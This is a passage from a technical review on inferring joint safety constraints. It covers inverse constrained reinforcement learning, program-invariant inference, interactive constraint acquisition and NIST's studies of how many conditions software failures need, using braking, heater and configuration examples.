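*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list of candidates with a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a number near 1 if the pair looks permitted and near 0 if it looks forbidden. Training alternates between the agent and the network. A simulated agent first learns to collect as much reward as it can under the current constraint. The network then adjusts to give higher numbers to what the expert did and lower ones to what the agent did. A penalty discourages unnecessary prohibitions.

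Such a network can in principle represent any rule about the present state and action, including the skid rule. But the main tests didn't require this ability. They used two simulated robots, one with 18 state variables and the other with 113, and both had to stay at or above −3 on the x-axis. The researchers chose this limit because the robots could run backwards more easily than forwards, so an unconstrained robot would probably break it. The second robot's learner had to find the one relevant variable among 113, but it never had to combine two variables.

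The method matched the expert's performance, and so did a competing method adapted from imitation learning. The two methods differed when Anwar and colleagues applied the constraints learned on the larger robot to a new type of robot and to a copy of the original with two disabled legs. With the competing method's constraint, the new robots committed no violations but earned less reward than robots trained with no constraint, because the constraint forbade too much. A learned constraint can therefore be badly wrong even when it leads to no violations and the true rule has only one variable.

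### Averages of safe behaviour

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method by David Lindner and colleagues that doesn't require knowledge of the expert's goal. For each expert, the method estimates the expected total of each feature over a run. It then accepts any behaviour whose totals lie in the *convex hull* of the experts' totals, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

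Whether this captures a joint condition depends on the features. Suppose they are simply speed and gap, and all runs last equally long. One expert always drives at 10 m/s with a 20 m gap, and another at 30 m/s with a 100 m gap. Compare two new drivers:

| Driver | Half the time | Other half | Average speed | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 m/s, 20 m gap | 30 m/s, 100 m gap | 20 m/s | 60 m |
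| Dangerous | 30 m/s, 20 m gap | 10 m/s, 100 m gap | 20 m/s | 60 m |

Their averages are identical, so a method that uses only these two features must accept both drivers or reject both. Here it accepts both, because the averages lie halfway between those of the two experts. A feature measuring time spent in the dangerous combination would tell them apart, but as with the skid rule, the designer would need to think of it beforehand.

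Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, object to Lindner's approach for a different reason. They argue that a learner that can only mix past behaviours may do very badly on a new task. They instead assume that the learner is given the reward for each of several tasks, and that all the tasks share one constraint. A kitchen robot, for example, should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. With only one task, a learner tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do. With several tasks, the experts visit more states, which shows that more states are safe.

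Kim and colleagues also give a condition under which a learner can identify the constraint exactly. It requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and each expert must have been able to obtain a higher reward by violating the constraint. For a 9-by-9 grid with eight possible moves, that means 648 experts.

They consider exact recovery the wrong goal for realistic problems. For a single task, they prove that enough training produces a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe. This guarantee is useful for having a robot repeat that task, but much weaker for reusing the learned rule, because a new task might reward a dangerous combination that the old one gave no reason to try.

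### Learning where failure becomes inevitable

A learner can also find a joint condition when the expert's rule has just one variable. Suppose a driver's only rule is that the gap to an obstacle must stay above zero. The car in the braking example needs 56 m to stop from 30 m/s, ignoring reaction time. If it gets any closer at that speed, it will crash whatever the driver does, so a driver who never crashes never enters such a state. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations whether the driver was avoiding only the crash or also every state that makes one inevitable.

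Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*. The *failure set* contains the states where failure has already happened. The *backward reachable tube* contains all the states from which failure is inevitable, including the failure set. They first showed that the best policies that avoid the failure set are exactly the best policies that avoid the tube, because any policy that enters the tube will later fail, and avoiding the tube also means avoiding the failure set.

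They then showed that an ideal learner recovers the tube by comparing how often the expert and an unconstrained agent visit each state. The unconstrained agent visits every state at least occasionally. The expert does the same outside the tube but never enters it. The ratio of the agent's visits to the expert's is therefore infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else.

The proof assumes a perfect learner and an expert whose behaviour is varied enough to cover the whole safe region. Real experts' behaviour is rarely that varied, though demonstrations from many tasks come closer to covering the region.

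To test the theory, Qadri and colleagues applied the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues to two simulated cars driving around a circular obstacle. Each car's state was its position and heading. The learner had about 200 safe demonstrations for each car, with different starting points and destinations. In the team's equations, the more agile car could reverse at a speed of up to 0.9 and the other at only 0.1, while a simulated disturbance could push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis.

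The agile car could almost always back away from the obstacle, so its tube was only slightly larger than the obstacle. The other car's tube was larger and depended more on heading. Near the obstacle, this car could be safe if it was facing away but was certain to crash if it was facing toward it.

The team calculated the true tubes on a grid of 8 million points and compared them with the learned constraints. The two matched only approximately, but the learned region was larger for the less agile car. The researchers attribute the errors to parts of the space that few demonstrations covered.

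This is the clearest case here of a learner finding a joint condition across different kinds of variable, and it had no unsafe examples to learn from. However, the state did not include speed, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would learn a braking rule.

### Moving a learned rule to another vehicle

The tube depends on the vehicle as well as the obstacle. If rain halves the car's braking deceleration to 4 m/s², its stopping distance at 30 m/s doubles from 56 m to about 113 m. A rule learned on one vehicle or surface may therefore be wrong for another.

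Qadri and colleagues analysed what happens when a planner uses a constraint from a different vehicle. If the constraint comes from a less agile vehicle, the planner avoids states that its own vehicle could handle. A constraint from a moderately agile vehicle also makes a less agile vehicle too cautious, because the planner has to avoid both the forbidden region and every state from which its own vehicle would inevitably enter that region. A constraint from a highly agile vehicle does not cause this problem, because it is almost the same as the failure set.

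This analysis assumes that the planner looks ahead, using its own vehicle's dynamics. A monitor that checks only the present state can make the opposite mistake. A car travelling at 30 m/s on a wet road, 80 m from an obstacle, passes the dry-road rule, which requires 56 m, but can't stop in time. Even if it brakes at once, it satisfies the dry-road rule for about another 47 m. When the monitor first detects a violation, the obstacle is about 32 m away and the car is still travelling at 23 m/s, so it hits the obstacle at about 16 m/s.

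One experiment proposed for future work is to learn a constraint from each of several vehicles and keep only the states that all of them forbid. This would bring the learned constraint closer to the failure set, which doesn't depend on the vehicle.

### What the standard benchmarks test

The survey by Liu and colleagues lists ten simulated robot tasks and two highway tasks that researchers use to compare these algorithms. Each has a limit on one quantity:

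| Quantity | Number of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 5 | a walking robot's x-coordinate must be at least −3 |
| Speed | 3 | a car's speed must be at most 40 m/s |
| Rotation speed of a leg | 2 | a hopping robot's must be at most 0.3 |
| Angle of a thigh | 1 | a walking robot's must be at most 0.6 |
| Distance to other cars | 1 | must be at least 20 m |

A learner that can output only separate limits could get a perfect score on all 12. To score well on the highway tasks, a learner still has to work out which of 76 observed quantities the rule concerns and roughly where the limit is. But the scores don't show whether a learner can represent a joint condition, even when both highway limits apply at once.

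The survey also covers grid worlds, where the learner has to locate obstacles. Each obstacle is a joint condition on two coordinates, but a learner that treats each square as a separate state can solve these tasks by listing the forbidden squares, without learning how one variable's limit depends on another.

The reasoning of Qadri and colleagues implies that even a one-variable limit can produce a joint condition if the robot can't stop instantly. A robot running towards the limit at −3 has to slow down before it gets there, and the faster it runs, the earlier it has to start. But the team notes that earlier research commonly used agile systems, for which this effect is small. The benchmark of Liu and colleagues wouldn't measure the effect directly, because it scores how often the trained agent breaks the limit and how much reward the agent collects before doing so, and neither score compares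 the learned rule with the tube.

The constraints a learner can recover also depend on who gives the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues note that human drivers adjust their speed and the gap they leave to suit the traffic, road rules and weather. But nobody knows the exact rules those drivers follow, so a learner's results couldn't be scored against them. The researchers therefore trained simulated experts to obey known limits. Those experts had to avoid collisions, but the benchmark's distance limit gave them no reason to leave more room at higher speeds, so their demonstrations may not contain a speed-dependent gap for a learner to recover.

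The survey notes that a fixed minimum distance could be "overly conservative or dangerously lax" depending on the conditions, and it lists constraints that change with the situation as an open problem.

The highway simulator already tracks speed and distance, so researchers could use it to test a joint condition. They could train the experts to keep a gap that grows with speed, then measure how often the learner's car gets too close at high speed. They would also need to measure how often it avoids short gaps at low speed, because a learner that rules out short gaps at every speed would pass the first test.

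## Learning rules from program runs, labelled examples and configuration files

Unlike the robot benchmarks, tools that learn rules about software have looked for relations between variables for about 25 years. They can find joint conditions on two, three or sometimes more variables, but usually only in forms from a predefined list. If the true rule's form isn't on the list, a tool may report no rule or a wrong one, and you can't tell from examples of acceptable behaviour alone that anything is missing.

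### Testing a fixed list of relations

An *invariant* is a property that holds every time a program reaches a certain point. Programmers rarely write invariants down, so someone who edits the code later can break one without noticing. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001), in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, described Daikon, a tool that infers likely invariants from test runs. It records the values of variables at the start and end of each procedure, then applies a list of templates to every variable, pair and triple. It discards a candidate as soon as one set of recorded values contradicts it. The numerical templates include these:

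| Variables | Templates |
|---|---|
| One | a constant, a range, a few possible values, never zero, a fixed remainder after division |
| Two | y = ax + b, x < y, y = \|x\|, or any one-variable template applied to x + y or x − y |
| Three | z = ax + by + c, or z as a function of x and y, such as their product or the larger of the two |

In the braking example, these templates would limit speed, gap, their sum and their difference. These limits form an octagon, which still admits 69% of the unsafe area in the box. Daikon also tests quantities calculated from the recorded ones, so an engineer could add stopping distance as a variable and reduce the rule to a comparison between two variables.

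The 2001 list can't express the rule for the heater with three switches, which is safe when each switch's position is the "exclusive or" of the other two. The list includes "and" and "or" but not "exclusive or". Adding that function would be easy, but it wouldn't help with four switches, because no check on only three of them can express the four-switch rule.

Ernst and colleagues first tried Daikon on small textbook programs whose author had derived them from formal specifications. It found every formally specified invariant in the two chapters they tested. For a program that sums an array, it also found that the variable N always equalled the array's length, an essential joint condition that the textbook's author had left out. Daikon also reported that N lay between 7 and 13, which was true only because the test arrays had those lengths. It no longer reported that range when the team used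 a different set of arrays.

*The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) reports that, in a set of Java programs, an automatic checker could prove over 95% of the properties Daikon reported, and that Daikon found over 90% of the properties needed for verification. *A comparative study of programmer-written and automatically inferred contracts* (Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer, 2009) compares an inference tool's output with the conditions programmers had written. The tool produced about five times as many relevant conditions as the programmers, but it found only about 60% of the programmers' own conditions, and about a third of its output was incorrect or irrelevant.

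### Searching for counterexamples

NumInv, the equation-finding tool of Nguyen and colleagues, can relate more than three variables. One of their test programs divides x by y to get a quotient q and a remainder r, and the joint condition x = qy + r relates all four variables.

At the program's inner loop, NumInv tracked six variables. It allowed products of up to two of them, which gave 28 possible terms, and solving its first equations gave seven candidate relations. For each candidate, NumInv added a line that the program could reach only if the candidate was false, then used the tool KLEE to search for inputs that would reach that line. KLEE found counterexamples to five candidates. After two more rounds of solving and checking, only two relations remained, and both were true. One was x = qy + r, and the other was about the loop's working variables.

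If KLEE finds no counterexample before its time runs out, NumInv accepts the relation, so a false one can survive. Even so, it did well on three sets of small programs:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Recover the documented invariants of arithmetic programs | 23 of 27 |
| Find how the number of loop steps depends on the inputs | 18 of 19 |
| Find invariants strong enough to prove a given property | 36 of 46 |

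Two of the four failures in the first test occurred because KLEE couldn't run programs with floating-point numbers. In the other two, the equation solver often stopped responding.

NumInv also can't express the braking rule, which is an inequality with a squared term. It looks for equations with powers and products, but its inequalities are limited to octagons. It also relies on running the program on new inputs. Someone with only a recording of safe driving can't do the equivalent, and wouldn't want to find the counterexamples by experiment.

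### Asking a user about candidate rules

In *constraint acquisition*, a learner works out the rules of a problem, such as timetabling, from examples that a user accepts or rejects. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (Tsouros and Stergiou, 2021) sets out the standard terms. The *vocabulary* is the list of variables and their possible values. The *constraint language* is the list of relations the learner may use, such as "not equal". Applying each relation to every suitable group of variables gives the *bias*, the full list of candidate constraints.

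An interactive learner chooses an example and asks the user whether it is acceptable. It may also make a *partial query*, giving values for only some variables and asking whether they already break a rule. If the user accepts the example, the learner eliminates every candidate that forbids it. If the user rejects it, at least one of the candidates that forbid it must be true, provided the bias contains the true rules.

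The learner has *converged* when all the sets of candidates that fit the answers allow exactly the same solutions. It has *collapsed* when no set of candidates fits the answers.

Suppose three machines share a power supply that can run any two but not all three. The language contains one relation, "not both on", so the bias has three candidate constraints, one for each pair. The true rule, "not all three on", isn't among them, and no combination of them is equivalent to it.

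A learner given only accepted examples can never detect this. An example in which machines 1 and 2 run together eliminates the candidate for that pair, and two more examples eliminate the others. The learner then has no constraints left, so it allows all three machines to run at once. Further accepted examples can't contradict a rule that allows everything, so accepted examples alone never cause a collapse, whatever the bias and the true rule.

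Now suppose the user also rejects the example with all three machines on. Every candidate constraint that forbids this example also forbids a pair the user has accepted. No set of candidates fits all the examples, so the learner collapses, which shows that the bias is inadequate. Without the accepted pairs, the learner would not have collapsed, because "machines 1 and 2 are not both on" would have explained the rejection.

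However, an interactive learner may never ask about all three machines. It asks only questions whose answers it can't predict, and it makes those predictions on the assumption that the bias contains the true rules. The outcome therefore depends on the order of the questions and on the algorithm:

| Questions and answers | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Each pair on, third machine off: yes, yes, yes | Converges with no constraints and allows all three on |
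| All three on: no. Then each pair: yes, yes, yes | Collapses |
| All three on: no. Machines 1 and 2: yes. Machines 1 and 3: yes | QuAcq2 concludes that machines 2 and 3 must not both be on |

The last row follows the steps of QuAcq2, an algorithm from *Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition* (Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues, 2021). Once QuAcq2 has eliminated two of the three explanations for the rejection, it adopts the third without asking the user about it. This is valid if the bias contains the true rules, which the researchers assume. They note that QuAcq2 therefore never collapses, whereas an earlier version could either collapse or learn the wrong rules. In this example, the assumption leads QuAcq2 to learn a rule that prevents the overload but also forbids a safe pair, and the user gets no warning.

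Adding "not all three on" to the language would solve the problem. Constraint acquisition can learn constraints on larger groups of variables when its bias, the set of candidate constraints, includes them. Tsouros, Berden and Guns (2023), in *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition*, tested their methods on a puzzle about placing eight marks on a ruler. Every true constraint in the puzzle compares the distances between two pairs of marks, so it involves four variables. Their best method needed 100 questions to learn the rules, while an existing method needed 233.

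The same researchers also studied the delays caused by a large set of candidate constraints (the bias). In a scheduling problem with about a million candidates, the existing method once made the user wait 20,372 seconds, more than five and a half hours, between questions. Their new method starts with a few variables and adds the others one at a time, which cut the longest wait to about seven seconds. But it needed 10,309 questions, compared with 8,012 for the existing method. Few people would answer even 8,012 questions, and the researchers assume that every answer is correct.

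### Replacing the user with a neural network

*Learning Symbolic Constraint Representations from Examples* (Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues, September 2026) addresses this by training a neural network to answer the questions. The network's answers are easy to get but sometimes wrong, so the paper pairs it with a simple learner called FastCA. FastCA picks a candidate constraint, chooses values that violate it, and queries the network on whether those values are acceptable. If they are, FastCA eliminates the candidate; otherwise, it looks for the true constraint on those variables. One wrong answer therefore does limited damage, whereas in other learners it can cause errors for the rest of the process.

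The team tested FastCA on ten problems, including Sudoku and nurse scheduling, with networks trained on three kinds of example:

| Training examples | Accuracy of the learned constraints |
|---|---|
| Complete solutions and non-solutions | 83–99%, but with a precision of zero |
| Mostly partial examples, with varying numbers of variables | 81–98% |
| Examples for each true constraint, showing only its variables | 86–100% |

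The first network classified complete solutions well but couldn't handle FastCA's queries, which involve only a few variables at a time. Its high accuracy is misleading because most candidates in a large bias are false, so a learner can score well without finding any of the true ones. The third network did best, but someone had to choose its training examples using knowledge of which variables each true constraint involved, and for a joint safety condition nobody may know that.

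The method makes answers easier to obtain, but it still needs an adequate bias. FastCA's proof of correctness assumes that the bias contains the true rules, and the questions FastCA asks make a missing rule especially hard to notice. With the three machines, it would ask about each pair, get three correct answers of "yes", and finish with no constraints. It would never ask about all three machines together, because no candidate constraint involves all three.

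The constraints in the ten problems involve at most two variables. In a separate test, networks trained to judge individual constraints on three or four variables, such as X + Y > Z, were right 97.7–99.1% of the time. So a network can judge a larger combination if it is trained on the right variables, but this test didn't require it to discover which variables to combine.

### Settings that are valid only in certain combinations

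Configuration files raise the same problem, because a program may accept each setting and still fail when the settings are combined. PHP, a programming language for websites, has one setting for the largest file a visitor can upload and another for the largest request the server will accept. If an administrator raises the file limit to 20 MB but leaves the request limit at 8 MB, a 15 MB upload fails even though both values are valid.

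A learner can treat each configuration file as a row in a table, with a column for each setting. Ernst and colleagues note that Daikon can read spreadsheets. Its template x ≤ y would express the rule that the file limit must not exceed the request limit.

Rules about three quantities are harder. Suppose a server runs several copies of a program, called workers, and their total memory use must not exceed the machine's memory. Three working servers have these settings:

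| Workers | Memory per worker | Machine's memory | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 GB | 16 GB | 12 GB |
| 3 | 4 GB | 16 GB | 12 GB |
| 12 | 4 GB | 64 GB | 48 GB |

Twelve workers with 4 GB each need 48 GB, so they don't fit on a 16 GB machine. But every pair of these three values occurs in a working server, so a learner that checks only which pairs of values have occurred together would accept the combination. Daikon's product template wouldn't catch this either, because it tests whether one variable equals the product of two others, and here the product only has to stay below a limit. As with the stopping distance, an engineer who suspected the rule could add the product as an extra variable.

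Files from working servers are all accepted examples, so they can't show that the list lacks a rule. Files from failed servers could, but only if the settings caused the failure. Many files may also be copies of one another. A simple count would include a hundred copies of one file as a hundred independent confirmations, though they are little better than a single example. Daikon's developers had a similar problem with variables that a program reads repeatedly without changing them. Ernst, Czeisler and colleagues (2000), in *Quickly Detecting Relevant Program Invariants*, tested ways to leave such repeats out of the count.

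The success rates reported above come from small programs, puzzles and schedules. They don't show how many faulty configurations these methods would catch, or how many false alarms they would raise.

### What it costs to look for relations

Every relational template greatly increases the number of candidates. By 2004, Daikon used 152 templates. In *Efficient Incremental Algorithms for Dynamic Detection of Likely Invariants*, Perkins and Ernst (2004) ran it on flex, a standard Linux tool, recording an average of 275 variables at each of 391 program points. The simplest version created over 750 million candidates and never finished. Their improved version finished because it skipped redundant candidates. For example, if two variables have always been equal, it tests only one of them until they differ.

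A person also has to read the output. In experiments from 2000, Daikon tested 5,497,210 candidate rules for one 136-line program. The data contradicted 99.6% of them and filters removed most of the rest, but 3,008 remained, or about 22 per line of code. Some of the candidates the filters removed had too little evidence. Daikon estimates the probability that each pattern would appear by chance in random data, and reports the pattern only if that probability is below a chosen limit.

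Accidental patterns multiply as rules involve more variables. Suppose a program has 20 on/off settings, all combinations are safe, and each setting is independently on in half of the files. A learner looks for groups of settings that are never all on together. Every such rule it finds is false, and the expected number depends on the size of the groups:

| Settings in the rule | Candidates | False rules from 20 files | False rules from 100 files |
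|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 190 | 0.6 | almost none |
| 3 | 1,140 | 79 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 1,333 | 8 |

More files solve this problem quickly when settings are often on, but not when they are rarely on. If each setting is on in only 10% of files, a learner given 100 files would still infer an average of about 1,030 false rules from the 1,140 groups of three, because most groups would never appear all on together by chance. A stricter statistical filter would remove these false rules, but also any true rule with equally little evidence.

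Another way to reduce the list is to test only variables that seem related. For example, Daikon can avoid comparing a temperature with a time. This saves work and removes meaningless patterns, but it requires judging which variables could interact. A tool that compared only quantities with the same unit would never compare a speed with a gap.

*Data-driven Numerical Invariant Synthesis with Automatic Generation of Attributes* (Bouajjani, Boutglay and Habermehl, 2022) presents a method that generates candidate limits from the data instead of listing them all in advance. The method needs both good and bad examples. It groups the good ones into simple shapes, such as boxes, and merges two shapes only if the result contains no bad example. The edges of the final shapes become the candidate limits, and a decision tree combines the useful ones into a rule. The method solved significantly more problems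 in a standard program-verification set than an otherwise similar method that listed its candidates in advance.

In the braking example, a single box around all three safe approaches would contain the crash at 30 m/s with a 20 m gap, so the method would keep at least two boxes. A decision tree could then produce the rule "at most 10 m/s, or a gap of at least 100 m". This rule is joint, although each limit concerns one variable. Without the crash in the data, however, the method could merge the boxes into one.

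## Failure records: how many conditions must coincide

Most software failures in the records NIST has studied since 1999 needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six at once. If that were true of all failures, testers could find every dangerous combination without trying every setting of the whole system. But the records include only failures that happened and somebody described, so they are better evidence that simple failures are common than that complex ones are rare.

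### Medical devices

Wallace and Kuhn (2001), in *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, examined the US Food and Drug Administration's records of devices recalled because of software problems between 1983 and 1997. They could identify the type of fault in 342 recalls. In 109 of these, the description was detailed enough to show how many conditions triggered the failure.

About two-thirds of the 109 failures required only one condition. For example, users of one device could set the carbon dioxide alarm above its upper limit without the alarm sounding. A tester could have found this by trying one value above that limit.

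Most of the other failures required two conditions at once. A ventilator could fail when its altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and its total flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. As with the microwave oven, a tester could have tried each value separately and seen nothing wrong.

Only three failures required more than two conditions. The most complex, in a pump, required four: the pump had given a demand dose (one that the patient requests), 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump time, and the battery was charged. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 16 combinations. Five well-chosen tests cover every pair of values, but they would include the dangerous combination only by luck. The tester would also have to think of trying 31 days, since someone who tried only 1, 7 and 30 days could run every combination of those values with the other settings and never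 trigger the failure.

Testing all pairs of settings would therefore have caught 106 of the 109 failures, or 97%, provided the testers chose the right values.

### Other kinds of software

*An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (Kuhn and Reilly, 2002) counted the conditions in 194 bug reports for the Mozilla web browser and 171 for the Apache web server. Kuhn and colleagues added 329 error reports from a system that NASA was building to manage scientific data. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a NIST guide, combined these results with two more data sets, one from a doctoral thesis on network security software and the other from an aircraft collision-avoidance program. The errors in the collision-avoidance program were planted, as Kuhn notes in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*.

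The table shows the percentage of failures that needed no more than the given number of conditions.

| Software | 1 condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA data system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
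| Collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

The one-condition column gives the share of failures that separate checks can catch. Trying every value of every input at least once would have exposed 68% of the NASA failures but only 17% of the network security failures. Some famous failures also needed only one condition. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the Ariane 5 rocket disaster required only a higher horizontal velocity than earlier rockets had reached. The warship USS Yorktown lost its computer network after someone entered a zero in a database field and the software divided by it.

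The proportions vary with the kind of failure as well as the kind of software. The 2010 guide also covers 3,045 security flaws that let an attacker make a service unavailable. One condition was enough for 93% of these, and none needed more than three.

The result was less encouraging for another NASA program, the Remote Agent, which planned operations for the Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help. Tests of all pairs of inputs found over 80% of the bugs that affected whether it reached a workable plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. The researchers didn't investigate combinations of three or more inputs, so nobody knows how many conditions had to coincide to trigger the missed bugs.

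### The interaction rule and covering arrays

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes an *interaction rule*, in which one or two factors cause most failures and progressively fewer failures involve three or more. If no failure involves more than t factors, testing every combination of t values is in some sense equivalent to testing everything.

Assuming that every failure has order six or less is a factorization assumption, because checks on groups of six variables would then describe the safe set exactly. The ten-switch heater violates this assumption because its failures have order ten.

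A *covering array* is a compact set of tests in which every combination of values of any t variables appears at least once. The earlier device, with 20 inputs that each take 10 values, has 10²⁰ complete settings and 48,450,000 four-way combinations.

Even the four-way combinations would be far too many to test one by one, but each test sets all 20 inputs and so covers 4,845 of them, one for each choice of four inputs. If no two tests covered the same combination, 10,000 tests would be enough. Some overlap is unavoidable, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests would do. For pairs, the same reasoning gives a minimum of 100 tests, and one tool produces a set of 180 that covers every pair.

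In general, the number of tests needed to cover every t-way combination grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, for n variables with v values each. Extra variables therefore add few tests. For example, 33 tests can cover every three-way combination of 34 on/off settings, which have about 17 billion possible configurations. But each increase of one in t multiplies the number of tests by roughly v. The 20-input device needs at least a million tests to cover all six-way combinations, so a tester who accepts six as the limit may be unable to run them all.

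A covering array can also miss every failure above its chosen order. In the 2010 guide's example for three on/off switches, the tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 cover all pairs of settings. These are also exactly the four safe positions of the three-switch heater, so the heater would never come on during those tests.

### Failures missing from the records

In the medical device study, 233 of the 342 recall reports had too little detail to count the conditions, often because the manufacturer had given the cause only as "software error". Testing pairs would have caught only 31% of the failures if all 233 needed three or more conditions, and 99% if none did. The figure of 97% applies to all 342 recalls only if the vague reports resemble the detailed ones. They may not, since a failure with one obvious trigger is easier to describe than one with four.

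The Mozilla sample has a similar problem. Kuhn and Reilly used only critical bugs that developers had already fixed and verified. A bug that nobody could reproduce would rarely be fixed and verified, and bugs that need an unusual combination of conditions are hard to reproduce. Kuhn and Reilly warn that people may have been finding the easier bugs.

The reports that do exist may also be inaccurate. Wilson (2021), in *The Secret Life of Bugs*, reviews a 2009 study that compared the electronic records of ten Microsoft bugs with interviews of 26 people. The study found the records deeply unreliable, especially the bug reports. Ten bugs at one company are a small sample, but NIST's researchers relied on the same kind of record without interviews to check it against.

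Complex faults may also stay hidden because their conditions seldom coincide. Suppose a program has one fault of each order from one to six, and each condition holds independently in a tenth of uses. In 100,000 uses, the order-one fault causes about 10,000 failures and the order-four fault about 10. The order-five fault has a 63% chance of appearing, and the order-six fault only a 10% chance. A list of the program's known bugs would probably stop at order four or five, even though the program has as many faults of order six as of order one.

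With 10 million uses, the sixth fault would cause about ten failures. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) similarly reports that when the use of a large application jumps, parts that have worked for months can suddenly fail, sometimes because new customers' records contain combinations of values that the software has never processed.

The medical, browser, server and NASA studies together counted the conditions in roughly 800 failure reports, and no failure needed more than six. Even if these reports were a random sample of all failures, about one failure in 270 could still need seven or more conditions. That rate may be acceptable for a web browser, but a rare failure can matter a great deal if it is severe. The recalled medical devices had caused no deaths or serious injuries, so their records are weak evidence about failures that do.

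### Problems with counting conditions

The number of conditions depends partly on who describes the failure. In 2004, Kuhn and colleagues attributed the failure of NASA's Mars Pathfinder to a complex series of events that deadlocked critical processes. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Advanced Combinatorial Test Methods for System Reliability*, reduced it to two conditions: the spacecraft was collecting a particular type of data, and tasks of intermediate priority exceeded a certain load. Both accounts can be true, but the failure looks detectable by pairwise testing only in the second.

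The recorded order of a failure can be too high or too low. Apache users often listed their configuration settings when reporting a bug, and some of those settings were probably irrelevant. Kuhn and Reilly counted cautiously, so some failures recorded as order six may have needed fewer conditions. Some browser reports, however, listed a single function as the cause, and that function may itself have set several conditions, which would make the recorded order too low.

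Continuous quantities cause a different problem, because a covering array needs a short list of values for each variable. Testers therefore divide the values into ranges within which they expect the software to behave alike, then test one or a few values from each range. For the ventilator, this works only if somebody tests a flow below 2.2 litres per minute.

Sometimes no single way of dividing values into ranges works for every situation. In the braking example, gaps of 20 m and 40 m are equally safe at 5 m/s, but at 15 m/s the car needs 29 m, so only the 20 m gap leads to a crash. Putting both gaps in the same range treats them as equivalent at every speed. Testing the highest speed with the shortest gap would still show that some combinations are dangerous, but not where the danger starts.

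The order of events matters too. The 2002 and 2004 papers both warn that covering arrays may not suit real-time software or other programs whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. An ordinary covering array lists settings, whereas the pump failure depended partly on what had happened in the previous 31 days. NIST has since developed covering arrays for sequences of events.

A covering array supplies only the inputs, so the tester still has to recognise a wrong result. A crash is obvious, but a program can also keep running and produce the wrong output. One remedy is to build checks into the program, such as squaring a calculated square root to see whether it gives the original number. In one experiment on smart cards, such checks found up to 90% of planted faults. For a joint safety condition, though, whoever writes the check must already know the condition.

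### Why most failures might really be simple

NIST's researchers suggest that complex failures should be rare because a program usually reaches a faulty line through a series of branches, and most branches test few variables. The 2010 guide analyses 7,685 branching statements in the software of two aircraft models. About 74% tested one variable, 94% at most two, and 99.8% at most six.

The remaining 19 statements tested more than six variables, and one of them tested 19, so complex conditions exist in real code but are uncommon. Nesting can also increase the number of variables involved, since a line inside three simple branches may depend on three or more. According to the guide, most of the failures in its data were more complex than the branches. This explanation also doesn't carry over to neural networks, which don't make decisions through explicit branches like these. Separate experiments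 are needed to find how many conditions must coincide for an AI model to fail.

*Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* (Kacker and Kuhn, 2016) turns the idea into a mathematical model. The model uses the distribution of branch conditions in code and the proportion of combinations already tested, and it closely reproduces the recorded failures. This makes the branch explanation more plausible, but it also implies that the pattern in the records depends on how much testing a program has had, as well as on how its programmers wrote it.

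If testing and use remove the easy faults first, the remaining failures should be more complex. Consistent with this, only 17% of failures in the network security products, which were already in use, had a single trigger. Kuhn and colleagues were surprised that the medical devices, also mostly finished products, had simpler failures than the browser and server, which were still in development. Poor testing is one possible reason, since Wallace and Kuhn note that many device makers had little experience with software.

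The defenders' best reply to the problem of missing records comes from programs small enough to test completely. NIST reports that in multiple studies, tests of four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing had found, though it acknowledges that covering arrays can't guarantee finding every defect. Exhaustive testing doesn't depend on anyone noticing and describing a failure, so these results avoid the reporting bias. But only programs with few inputs, or few values for each, can be tested exhaustively, and those programs have less room for complex interactions.

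Another reply is that covering arrays only need to do better than the alternatives. The 2009 article reports a comparison on ten commercial projects, in which one small team chose tests by its usual methods and another tested all pairs. On average, the second team found 2.4 times as many defects per hour and 13% more defects in total. It also found every defect that the first team found. Justin Hunter, a coauthor of the article whose company sells a tool for this kind of testing, ran the comparison.

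*Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* proposes calculating the share of two-way, three-way and larger combinations that a set of tests covers. For the 20-input device, the 180 tests that cover all pairs can cover at most 18% of the three-way combinations and 1.8% of the four-way ones. These figures are useful before approving the device, but they don't measure the *residual failure*, the share of accepted cases that still fail under combinations the tests did not run. The untested combinations might all be safe, or a few might be both dangerous and common.

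### Later studies

More recent work has looked beyond a program's inputs. Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2016), in *How do bugs surface?*, studied how the conditions that trigger bugs depend on the workload, the application and its environment. They also examined how these conditions change over time and how they relate to the difficulty of fixing a bug. A covering array built only from a program's inputs could therefore cover every combination it lists and still leave out a condition in the environment.

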